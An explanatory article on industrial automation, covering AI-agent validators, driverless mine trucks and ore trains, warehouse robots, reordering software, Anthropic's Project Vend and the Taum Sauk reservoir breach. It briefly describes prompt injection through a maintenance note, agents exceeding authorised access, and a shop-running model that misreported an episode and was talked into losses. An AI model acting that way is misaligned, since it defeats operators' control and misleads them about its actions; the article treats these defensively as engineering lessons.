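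TechTarget, by contrast, argues that agents are useful for coordinating work around machines but should not be confused with the systems that run them. It calls the term "digital co-worker" hype, though useful shorthand. Xia also regards the Stuttgart systems as assistants and wants people to review their actions and be able to override them. On this view, doing well at reading documents and assigning technicians is weak evidence that an agent can run a reactor.

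The coordination view describes late 2026 more accurately, but how much authority agents should have in five years depends at least as much on the validators as on the language models. If 10% of a model's proposals are unsafe and the validator misses 5% of those, one proposal in 200 is unsafe and accepted. A model that made a tenth as many unsafe proposals would reduce this to one in 2,000 if the validator still caught the same share. It might not, because a better model's mistakes could be harder to spot.

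All of this assumes that the agent acts only through the validator. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do. In a plant, an agent with a password for an engineering workstation might be able to change a PLC program directly, or raise the limits the validator enforces. Telling the agent in its prompt not to do so would offer little protection.

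Vyas and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads. For example, a maintenance note could contain an instruction to ignore a high-temperature alarm, which the agent might treat as legitimate.

Engineers need to enforce an agent's limits outside the language model. They can give the agent read-only access to plant data and let it propose changes only through a validator. The validator and its limits should be kept on a computer that the agent cannot alter, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) should reject values outside its own fixed range. Engineers should also store logs where the agent cannot change them, so that investigators can reconstruct what it read, what it proposed and what the equipment did.

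## Mines, freight, warehouses and purchasing

Language models rarely move industrial equipment without approval, but other software has driven haul trucks in mines for more than a decade. Software now also drives ore trains and some freight trucks, controls warehouse robots, and reorders stock. The work left to people differs at each stage of the supply chain.

| Stage | What the machine decides | What people at a distance still do |
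|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | Which load to fetch, the route, speed and braking | Maintain the map, close areas, deal with stopped trucks |
| Ore train | Speed and braking within the signalling limits | Schedule trains, watch cameras, send repair crews |
| Freight truck | Steering, speed and braking | Answer the truck's questions, send help |
| Warehouse robot | Its path, or how to grip an item | Identify items the robot cannot |
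| Purchasing | When and how much to order, sometimes the price | Set targets and spending limits, handle exceptions |

### How a driverless haul truck finds its way

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The number has grown since, though recent figures come mainly from suppliers. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) claims that the company alone has automated more than 2,500 trucks. The fleet it announces has six trucks, which so far run without safety drivers only during the day.

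Each truck follows a virtual map of the mine's roads, intersections, loading points and dumps. Central dispatching software assigns the truck a destination and a route, and gives it permission to use the next stretch of road. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning and uses sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to look for obstacles. The truck brakes if something enters its path.

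Bulldozers, graders, water carts and light vehicles still have drivers and often have to work among the autonomous trucks. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, told *Australia's Mining Monthly* that it admits only trained people and specially equipped vehicles to its autonomous zones (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*). The equipment reports each vehicle's position, and the system draws a boundary around the vehicle that the trucks must not cross. A screen in the cab shows the driver where the trucks are about to go. Excavators also have drivers, because no manufacturer had automated loading when the article was published in 2024.

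People build the virtual map and keep it up to date as digging changes the mine. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), based on interviews with 25 workers at a mine in Western Australia, describes how they also clear objects that trucks have stopped for and call trucks in to load. The control room operator, who may be in Perth, cannot see how slippery a road is and relies on people in the mine to report it. If a worker forgets to lock an area on the system before entering, a truck may drive in.

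### A turn that was only on the map

In August 2014, a driverless truck hit a water cart, which sprays roads to keep down dust, because the truck's route included a turn that nobody had marked on the ground. WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's mines regulator, describes the collision in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The regulator has also published as DMIRS and the Department of Mines and Petroleum.

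The operator in the control room had directed the truck to turn right and loop round to stop under an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system but had no signs or markings. The water cart was coming the other way in the dark. Its driver had a screen that showed the truck's path but had not fully taken in that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart while travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

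The obstacle detection worked, but it had too little room. A vehicle's stopping distance is roughly:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), with an invented delay of half a second and deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the truck needs about 30 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs about 67 metres. Sensors cannot prevent a collision with a vehicle that first appears within that distance, so the trucks depend on everyone knowing the routes in advance.

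The following year, the regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" as a risk. It also recommends separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, and suggests separate roads for light vehicles.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 of the regulator's incident summaries on driverless haul trucks, from January 2010 to May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a crewed vehicle moved into a truck's path. Seven of these ended in a collision. The screens meant to prevent such incidents sometimes contributed to them. One driver was looking at a screen between the front seats when his vehicle came within about four metres of a truck.

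Another driver drove straight through an intersection less than ten metres in front of a braking truck and did not stop or report it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. That trust would be dangerous on a wet road, where a truck lost traction in ten of the 53 summaries. Two of those slides ended with one driverless truck hitting another. A human driver who sees a freshly watered ramp can slow down before reaching it, but a driverless truck may start braking only after its wheels have slipped.

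### When the connection comes back

Driverless trucks stop when they lose communications. This can still be dangerous, because people then walk up to the trucks, which may start moving again when the connection returns.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes an incident in December 2019 that nearly injured two workers. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, two autonomous trucks had stopped, and the workers went to drive them away manually. Everyone assumed that the trucks had lost their connection, but they were still connected. They had stopped because crewed vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was keeping the trucks clear of those vehicles.

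Staff believed that the trucks could not move and began removing the disconnected vehicles from the system. Once they removed the last one, nothing was keeping the trucks stopped. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command as the two workers were about to climb aboard. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other jumped out of the way. Neither had noticed the lights on the trucks showing that they were not in a mode that was safe to approach.

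In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine lost its connection while reversing and stopped. When coverage returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still at first, but then it reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think some kind of communications failure was involved, and point out that the vehicle behind could have had people in it.

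The other collision did involve a crewed machine. In August 2023, an outage stopped work at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, and an excavator driver lowered the bucket and left the cab. The connection returned as the driver was on the way back, according to *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023) from RSHQ, the Queensland mines regulator. A truck waiting to be loaded began reversing towards the excavator, and the driver could not move the boom in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder, but nobody was injured. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that none of the equipment was defective.

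The regulator advised mines to review how they start up after an outage. One option is to keep every truck stopped until someone on the ground confirms the area is clear. This would probably have prevented all three incidents, but if a failed trailer stopped 40 trucks, a crew would have to check all 40 before production could resume. Managers would be tempted to shorten the checks, much as Enbridge's staff stretched the ten-minute limit on their pipeline.

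### What the safety figures count

The best-known figure for haul trucks is a fall of more than 90% in the incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) for this figure, but the same study found a much smaller difference between crewed and driverless trucks. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours driven, 11% fewer than the 968 for crewed trucks.

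Both figures could be right. The 90% figure compares the whole mine, with both types of truck, at different times. The mine opened only in 2013, so new roads, more experienced staff and better procedures may explain much of the fall. The 11% figure compares the two types of truck directly and is the better guide to what automation changed, although the two types may have worked on different roads or in different years. At a rate of about one incident per thousand hours, most incidents must have been minor, so neither figure is much evidence about deaths.

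The main argument that driverless trucks save lives is that nobody is in the cab. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes the death of a driver in Western Australia in August 2018, who lost control of a loaded truck on a long ramp and crashed into a windrow, the bank of earth at the edge of a haul road. A driverless truck could slide down the same ramp, but no driver would be killed. Taking drivers out of the cab also removes the risk that they tire at the wheel and ends their exposure to dust and vibration there.

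Other risks have grown or appeared: errors in the virtual map, unexpected restarts, and people misreading what a truck is about to do. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard was the driver's awareness for crewed trucks and the condition of the road for driverless ones.

Both changes can be hard to see in total injury figures. In the United States in 2025, haulage equipment accounted for 13 of 33 mining deaths (39%) but only 426 of 4,792 non-fatal injuries (9%), according to figures from the federal mines regulator in KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. If automation had prevented all those accidents, non-fatal injuries would have fallen by only 9%, which could pass for a normal year-to-year change. New dangers can be just as hard to see, because an injury count would not include people who escaped unhurt, such as the two workers who were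 boarding trucks in 2019.

The Western Australian code partly addresses this problem by making any movement without a command reportable, even if it causes no harm. The regulator would also need the hours that driverless trucks worked to turn these reports into a rate. The 53 incident summaries don't include those hours, and the fleet grew much larger over those 11 years.

### From train driver to remote monitoring

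Rio Tinto moved its ore trains to driverless operation in steps. In 2017, trains began running automatically with drivers still aboard to watch. That October, one ran nearly 100 km with nobody on it. In July 2018, the company announced its first driverless delivery of ore, a 280 km trip from Tom Price to the port at Cape Lambert, which operators monitored from Perth.

The change split up the driver's job. A computer on the train controls the speed and brakes, within limits set by the signalling system. Cameras on the locomotives and at level crossings show some of what the driver used to see. Staff in Perth schedule the trains and watch for problems, but someone has to travel to a train that breaks down.

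Driving a train is simpler than driving a haul truck because a train needs no steering and the signalling already keeps trains apart. However, a loaded ore train is more than two kilometres long and stops so slowly that obstacle detection offers little protection. The train must therefore not receive permission to enter an occupied stretch of track.

Human drivers make mistakes too. In March 2024, a BHP driver at Port Hedland moved an ore train forward to stop behind a stationary one, but ran into the back of it at low speed. The driver had been sleeping badly and was unaware of some of their own actions after setting off, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024). The BHP train that ran away in 2018 was also crewed.

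Rio Tinto's most serious recent accident happened on 13 May 2024, about 80 km from Karratha, and damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives. Accounts differ on which train was moving. Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* reports that an autonomous train ran into stationary loaded wagons. According to *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia*, the rail safety regulator said that a recovery train had hit the driverless train it was sent to retrieve after a mechanical failure.

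The Mining and Energy Union claims that someone sent an override command to the wrong train. It also says that people repairing the broken-down train had to flee after a mayday call, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. Rio Tinto said that nobody was nearby and that its reviews had found its signalling, software and procedures safe.

No published official finding settles the matter. The ATSB did not investigate, and the rail regulator's inquiry was still open when Australia's Mining Monthly published *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. If the regulator's first account is right, the danger arose during the recovery of a stopped vehicle, as it did with the two haul trucks in 2019. In that case, the company's breakdown rules would matter more than how well the software drives in normal operation.

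### Remote assistance on the road

Mines can close their roads to the public, but freight trucks on public highways encounter roadworks, police officers and other drivers. When the software in a driverless vehicle cannot resolve a situation, the company running it uses remote assistance, in which a person responds to the vehicle's request for help but does not steer.

Suppose a truck reaches a lane partly blocked by traffic cones. It slows down or stops, then sends camera images to an assistance centre, where a remote assistant either tells it whether the lane is closed or marks a route around the cones. The truck's software then plans the movement, checks that the way is clear and drives. It can still brake for a pedestrian the assistant never saw.

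Delays would be much more dangerous if a person were steering the truck remotely. At 100 km/h, a truck travels 14 metres in half a second, so a short delay in the video could put it in the wrong lane. With remote assistance, a delay usually means the truck waits longer. But a truck waiting in a live traffic lane is a hazard, so it must be able to find a safe place to stop without help.

A wrong answer from a remote worker can also cause an accident, because the software may rely on that worker for a fact it could not work out. In January 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi ran a red light in San Francisco after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction, Brad Templeton reported in *Forbes*. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell.

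Driverless freight is much newer than driverless haulage in mines. The US company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the trucks, although Aurora said the software did not need one. By October, Aurora reported more than 100,000 miles driven by the software alone. Large trucks in the United States have fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would almost certainly have driven that far without a fatal crash.

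### Robots in the warehouse

Many warehouse robots carry shelves of goods to people who pick out the items. Central software assigns each robot a shelf and a path, much as haul trucks are assigned their routes, and people normally stay out of the robots' area. Amazon workers who have to enter it are given a vest that signals their position, so that nearby robots slow down or stop. Crewed vehicles in a mine carry equipment for the same purpose, but warehouse robots are lighter and slower than haul trucks and can usually stop without blocking anything important.

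A robot arm that picks items may fail to detect where one plastic bag ends and the next begins. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company, sends an image of the items to a remote worker, who marks where to grip, and the arm then completes the pick. If the worker marks the wrong spot, the arm usually just drops a parcel, so this is one of the safest settings for remote assistance.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Workers there walked less, but they picked faster and repeated the same movements more often. Since minor injuries are more common, a warehouse's total injury count could rise even as severe injuries, which matter most, fell.

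### Automatic reordering

Companies automated much of the decision about when to buy more stock long before language models existed. A typical program subtracts each sale from the stock record and places an order when the stock falls below a target. It can also update the target as demand changes, which can turn small changes in demand into much larger changes in orders further up the supply chain.

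Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each keep two weeks' stock, based on the latest week's demand. Every week, each orders enough to replace what it sold and to bring its stock to the new target:

order = this week's demand + 2 × (this week's demand − last week's demand)

Orders cannot fall below zero, and they arrive before the next week begins. Customers have been buying 100 units a week, and from week 1 on they buy 110.

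| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales becomes a 270% rise in the manufacturer's order for materials, followed by a week with no order at all. Each company treats its customer's restocking as if it were lasting demand, so the change triples at each step. (In week 2, the formula gives the manufacturer a negative order of −170, so it orders nothing and has 170 units too many. Using up that surplus cuts its order in week 3 from 190 to 20.)

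Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, traced it to four causes: updated forecasts like these, orders saved up into large batches, temporary discounts, and customers who order more than they need during shortages because they expect to receive only part of their order. People produce the effect too, but a buyer might phone a customer to ask why an order has nearly doubled, while a program repeats its rule every week unless someone has built in a check.

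Sharing information is the most direct remedy. If all three companies based their stock targets on the 110 units that customers actually bought, the manufacturer's order would peak at 170 instead of 370. Software can share sales data more easily than people can, so a well-designed automatic system could reduce the effect. Another remedy is to close only part of the gap between current stock and the target each week, but a company that does this risks running short if demand keeps rising.

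Some purchasing software also negotiates. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a chatbot bargained with 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses but does not resell. It reached agreement with 64% of them and saved an average of 1.5%. Walmart's staff chose the suppliers and set the terms the chatbot could offer, which limited how much a bad deal could cost.

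### Project Vend

Anthropic, an AI developer, gave a language model much more freedom in an experiment called Project Vend. In spring 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, stocked the shop.

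The model found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money, and its balance fell from about $1,000 to below $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model only noted the request for later. After someone asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

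The model's strangest behaviour began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, its replies took on an annoyed tone. The next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that it was a language model, it tried to contact Anthropic's security staff. It then falsely described the episode as an April Fool's joke and resumed its normal work. Anthropic could not fully explain what had happened.

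In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The models had improved, but the shopkeeper could also now see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which helped less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternity.

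Customers could still talk the shopkeeper into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a fixed-price contract for future delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. In a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters persuaded the shopkeeper to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

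The losses were small because the shop was small. A factory that gave an agent like this a larger budget could limit the damage with ordinary controls, such as a list of approved suppliers, a spending limit and a block on selling below cost. That block would have stopped the agent from selling the metal cubes at a loss, however persuasive the customer was.

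## Faults that pass unseen at unattended sites

A limit on a water level, like a rule against selling below cost, works only if the recorded figure is right. If the measurement is wrong, a controller can keep every reading within its limits while the real process goes far outside them. At an unattended site, nobody is there to notice. Measurement errors of this kind occurred at a reservoir in Missouri and in a simulated timber kiln in Sweden. On an ore train in Western Australia, the hidden fault was in how the brakes and their safeguards worked together.

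### A reservoir without a spillway

The Taum Sauk power station, about 90 miles southwest of St. Louis, stores energy by pumping water to a reservoir on a levelled mountain top, usually at night. During the day, the water runs back down through the turbines. In 2005, staff at the utility AmerenUE in St. Louis decided when to pump and when to generate. Operators at the company's Osage power station carried out their instructions over a microwave link.

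A rockfill bank more than a mile long, topped by a ten-foot concrete wall, surrounded the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk. The reservoir had no spillway, a channel that lets surplus water escape safely, so only stopping the pumps in time could keep it from overflowing. The federal energy regulator later appointed three engineers to investigate. Their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), names only one other pumped-storage project of the mid-1960s without a spillway, Cabin Creek in Colorado. Its operators also once pumped in too much water, but that dam survived. Its builders had compacted clean rock in layers, whereas much of the bank at Taum Sauk was loose rock mixed with sand and finer material.

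In autumn 2004, AmerenUE lined the reservoir with a plastic membrane to reduce leaks, and replaced the level gauges. The old gauges had been bolted to the concrete, but new bolts would have pierced the liner. Contractors instead attached plastic pipes to two steel cables that ran down the slope and were anchored only at the top and bottom. Pressure sensors hung inside the pipes, deep in the reservoir. The pressure rose with the depth of water above the sensors, so software could calculate the water level.

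Each sensor hung from the wall on a cable of fixed length. If moving water pushed the pipe sideways into a curve, the sensor had to rise, and with less water above it, its reading fell. For a shallow curve, the rise is roughly:

rise = (8 · s² / 3L) · sin θ

Here, s is the sideways movement at the middle of the curve, L is the length of the curved section, and θ is the angle of the slope. After the accident, AmerenUE measured a sideways movement of 14 feet over a length of 119 feet. On Taum Sauk's slope, which drops one foot for every 1.3 feet across, the formula gives a rise of about 2.7 feet, close to the three feet that Hendron and colleagues report. The pipes straightened in the days after the accident, so the error that night was probably larger.

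AmerenUE also hired an engineering firm, RIZZO, which blamed the turnbuckles, the threaded connectors that joined the pipes to the cables. Some had less than an inch of thread engaged, and none had a locking nut, so vibration in the flowing water could unscrew them.

The new gauges reduced the safety margin even while they were accurate. The wall had settled by about a foot since the 1960s, and the old gauge had sunk with it, so when operators filled the reservoir to 1,596 feet on the old gauge, the water was actually at 1,595. They kept the 1,596-foot target with the new gauges, which measured true height. According to RIZZO, this used up half of the two-foot margin between the water and the top of the wall.

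### Eleven weeks of warnings

From August 2005, the level readings were erratic when both pumps ran. On 27 September, while the controls showed 1,596 feet, two employees drove up to the reservoir and noticed wet patches on the wall. They climbed onto their vehicle and saw that the water was within four inches of the top of the wall. Back at the plant, one of them removed a sensor that disagreed with the other two and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

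By 7 October, staff knew that the pipes had moved and that the readings were too low. They lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal email. AmerenUE also planned a repair but had still not made it more than two months later.

A fixed correction makes sense if the error is constant. The error at Taum Sauk changed from day to day, because the pumps pushed the pipes out of line and the outgoing water may have partly straightened them. The lower stop setting left three feet between the displayed level and the lowest part of the wall, but the error grew to about four feet.

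RIZZO suspects that AmerenUE was relying on its backup, two probes near the top of the wall that could stop the pumps when water touched them. Someone had raised both probes by more than a foot, and investigators could not establish who did it or when. AmerenUE had also changed the program so that the probes would stop the pumps only after both, rather than either one, had been wet for a full minute. This made a wave less likely to stop the pumps, but it also meant that the backup could not stop them if the higher probe stayed dry.

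| Height | Feet |
|---|---|
| Higher backup probe, as found | 1,597.7 |
| Highest water level, 14 December (estimate) | 1,597.6 |
| Lower backup probe, as found | 1,597.4 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Higher backup probe, as designed | 1,596.2 |
| Lower backup probe, as designed | 1,596.0 |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Level on the screen when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |

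The wall had settled unevenly. Its top was at about 1,598 feet beside the probes but a foot lower elsewhere, so water would pour over the low section before it reached either probe. AmerenUE had surveyed the low point in November 2004, and staff measured how far the probes were from the top of the wall in September 2005. The company had the figures it needed to see that the backup could not work, but apparently nobody compared them.

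One employee came close to finding the flaw in the backup, pointing out in the email of 7 October that the lower probe, seven inches from the top of the wall, should have responded on 27 September if the water was only four inches from the top. The two employees had probably looked at a low section of the wall, where water four inches from the top was still about nine inches below the probe. Anyone who investigated why the probe had not responded would have found the flaw.

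On the night of 13 December, operators at Osage began filling the reservoir with both pumps. One pump stopped automatically at 4:39 am. At 5:15, the operator stopped the other by hand, on instructions from St. Louis to stop just short of the automatic limit. By then, water had been running over the wall for about eight minutes. The bank gave way at about the same time, and 4,350 acre-feet of water (5.4 million cubic metres) escaped in about 25 minutes, an average of about 3,600 cubic metres a second. The flood ran through a state park and campground.

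### Would staff on site have prevented it?

AmerenUE claimed that staff on site would probably not have prevented the breach. This is plausible for a night shift in the powerhouse, roughly 800 feet below the reservoir. The screens there showed the same false level as those at Osage, and the staff would have had only eight minutes, in the dark, to discover the overflow and stop the pump.

The claim is much weaker for someone whose job is to look at the water. On the morning before the breach, the screens showed the full reservoir at 1,591.7 feet, more than five feet below the lowest part of the wall. A second pressure gauge, on the pipe that feeds the turbines, read 1,595.9 feet, which would have put the water about 13 inches from the top. A person at the wall could have found the error with a torch and a tape measure.

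Two people had already found the water too high in September, and the company responded by adjusting a number in its software. Technicians inspected the reservoir every day, but according to RIZZO, nobody had told them that the water should stay two feet below the top. If people on site had known that limit and had the authority to stop the pumps, they could probably have prevented the breach weeks before it happened.

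### A train that held for an hour

Taum Sauk's instruments gave false readings. Most of the equipment on BHP's ore train M02712 worked as designed, but the combination let the 42,500-tonne train run away with nobody aboard (ATSB, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712*, 2022).

The train had two brake control systems. In the older one, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and letting the air out applies the brakes on each wagon in turn. BHP had added an electronic system that sends a signal along a cable and applies all the brakes at once, while the pipe stays full of air.

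At 3:38 am on 5 November 2018, a connector in the cable separated. The electronic system detected the break and applied the emergency brakes. The train stopped on a 1.5% slope, the steepest on that part of the line. Most of its 268 wagons lost power from the locomotive, so their brake controls switched to batteries. By design, these controls would shut down after 60 minutes and release the brakes.

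The driver could have prevented the release by moving the brake handle to its pneumatic emergency position before leaving the cab. This would have let the air out of the pipe and held the brakes on without electricity. But the driver, who knew the electronic brakes were on, left the handle where it was and climbed down to apply the handbrakes. The ATSB found that the procedure relied on the driver's memory and that BHP had not clearly explained why this step mattered. Controllers in Perth spoke to the driver every ten minutes, but BHP had few ways to check that a driver had completed every critical step.

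A maintenance crew arrived at 4:22 to apply handbrakes from the rear. It started on the wrong train, an empty one on the next track, and nobody in Perth learned of the mistake until 5:02. The mistake probably made little difference, because the driver had applied roughly 110 handbrakes in 45 minutes, and even a crew working twice as fast would have added fewer than 80 before the hour was up. The controller had asked for 101% of the handbrakes, in effect all of them.

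At 4:38, the driver heard air escaping from the brakes and felt the train lurch forward. In the scramble, the driver slipped, knocked the radio off its channel and could not report the runaway until 4:46. The driver of the empty train had called Perth at 4:44.

Several safeguards responded to the runaway, or could have, but each depended on something that was missing:

| Equipment | What it did | What it depended on |
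|---|---|---|
| Electronic brakes | Stopped the train, then released after 60 minutes | Power from the cable, or batteries for up to an hour |
| Air brakes | Stayed off because the pipe was still full | The driver moving the handle |
| Automatic train protection | Detected the movement and requested braking | The electronic brake system, which could no longer reach most wagons |
| Red signal set by Perth | Triggered another request for braking | The same electronic brake system |

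The train protection could not let the air out of the brake pipe when the electronic brakes failed to respond. BHP had introduced the new brakes and modified the train protection between 2011 and 2015, but mostly managed each change separately. An engineer who tested any of these parts against its specification might have found nothing wrong. The break in the cable both started the 60-minute countdown and left the train protection unable to stop most of the wagons.

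The controllers in Perth could not stop the train, so they told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to safety. At 5:20, they set the points ahead of the runaway so that it would have to cross from one track to the other at speed. It reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60 km/h, and derailed at 144 km/h after about 91 km. The crash destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and about 2 km of track, but injured nobody. The controllers were well placed to make the decision about the points because they could see and direct the whole line.

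BHP now requires the driver to fill in a form and confirm each action with train control before leaving the cab, so a second person has a chance to notice a missed step. A train protection system that could empty the brake pipe by itself would not depend on either person.

### The drifting sensor in a Swedish kiln

Software that monitors readings all night can still miss a fault like the one at Taum Sauk. RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested AI agents in a simulated sawmill, the Swedish trade outlet etn.se reported in 2026. The agents' task was to monitor a kiln for drying timber and diagnose faults, and they could request actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the AI models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm.

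The result is a useful warning, but it is hard to know how widely it applies. etn.se does not name the models, list their tools or give the number of runs, so the failure could reflect weak models or a lack of information. If the drifting sensor was the agents' only evidence about humidity, an experienced kiln operator with the same data could have missed the fault too. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasized the tools, saying an agent is only as good as what they let it see.

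RISE is working on ways to give agents more context, such as where a sensor is, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable for that process. A reading of 50°C can be normal in a kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. This context should help an agent reject absurd values, but it will help less with sensor drift, because the readings stay plausible. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

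### Why a control loop hides drift

As in the earlier chilled-water example, a feedback loop keeps a drifting sensor's reading at its setpoint. Suppose the air in a continuous timber-drying kiln should be at 60% relative humidity, and the sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 percentage points a day. The controller opens the vents a little further to bring the reading back down, which makes the air too dry. The timber's surface then dries faster than its core, and the wood can crack. The figures below are invented.

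| Day | Reading | Real humidity | Vent opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 60% | 58% | 33% |
| 40 | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 60 | 60% | 54% | 39% |

An alarm on the humidity reading would never go off, however tightly it was set, because the vents open further to keep the reading the same. Software that compared today's vent opening with the average of the previous seven days would detect a difference of only 0.6 percentage points, which ordinary variation would hide. By day 60, the vents would be open nine points further than just after the last calibration. Monitoring software therefore needs a fixed reference as well as a recent one. A change in the weather or the timber could also move the vents, so the difference would justify checking the sensor but would not prove it wrong.

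Limits on an agent's commands do not solve this problem either. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Its validator limits the setpoint, the size of each step and the total change, and checks whether a person has recently changed something. After writing a setpoint, the system reads the value back to confirm that the plant received it. A small, permitted change based on a false humidity reading would still pass all of these checks, though the limit on total change would at least stop the agent from following a drifting sensor indefinitely.

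### Measurements of different kinds

More sensors of the same kind in the same place would not have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk. Averaging three readings reduces random errors, but if the pipes lift every sensor by four feet, the average is still about four feet too low.

The gauge on the turbine pipe was more useful because it did not move with the sensors in the reservoir. In the first three months of 2005, the two measurements agreed closely when the reservoir was full. On 13 December, they differed by 4.2 feet, both when the reservoir was full and after operators had lowered the water by ten feet. The gauge was less precise and gave a usable level only when the water was still. But the water was still at some point on most days, so a program could have compared the two measurements then and raised an alarm if they differed by, say, two feet.

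When two gauges disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The safe response is to act on the more dangerous reading until someone has checked. At Taum Sauk, this would have meant stopping the pumps with the water about four feet lower, giving up roughly 5% of the reservoir's capacity. AmerenUE would have lost some electricity sales until it repaired the pipes, a small loss compared with losing the reservoir.

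Some instruments work well only in certain conditions. The dry-air plant in *Narrow and Deep* has relative-humidity sensors and dew-point sensors, which measure the temperature at which moisture starts to condense. The relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant usually runs, so its rules give priority to the dew-point sensors. An agent without that rule might average readings from the two kinds, or trust whichever kind was more numerous.

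Measuring the wood instead of the air may be a better check for timber. Sawmills in Sweden rarely do this during drying because staff have to attach and remove probes for every batch, according to RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln*. In that project, researchers installed a thermal camera to measure the moisture of whole stacks of timber. A drifting humidity sensor would not cause errors in the camera's readings, though the camera can have errors of its own.

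### A balance check at Taum Sauk

A mass balance is another way to check a level without a second level gauge. Water that goes into a reservoir has to stay there or come out, so the expected change in level is:

expected rise = (flow in − flow out) × time ÷ surface area

On the evening of 13 December, soon after the second pump started, the displayed level stayed at about 1,550 feet for 12 minutes. Hendron and colleagues calculated that two pumps should have raised the water by about ten feet an hour at that height. They concluded that the sensors were probably rising about as fast as the water.

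The pumps could deliver up to 3,000 cubic feet a second each, and a rise of ten feet an hour then implies a surface of about 2.16 million square feet, or 50 acres. Over those 12 minutes (720 seconds), the check would have given:

- expected rise: 6,000 × 720 ÷ 2,160,000 = 2.0 feet
- displayed rise: 0 feet
- discrepancy: 2.0 feet

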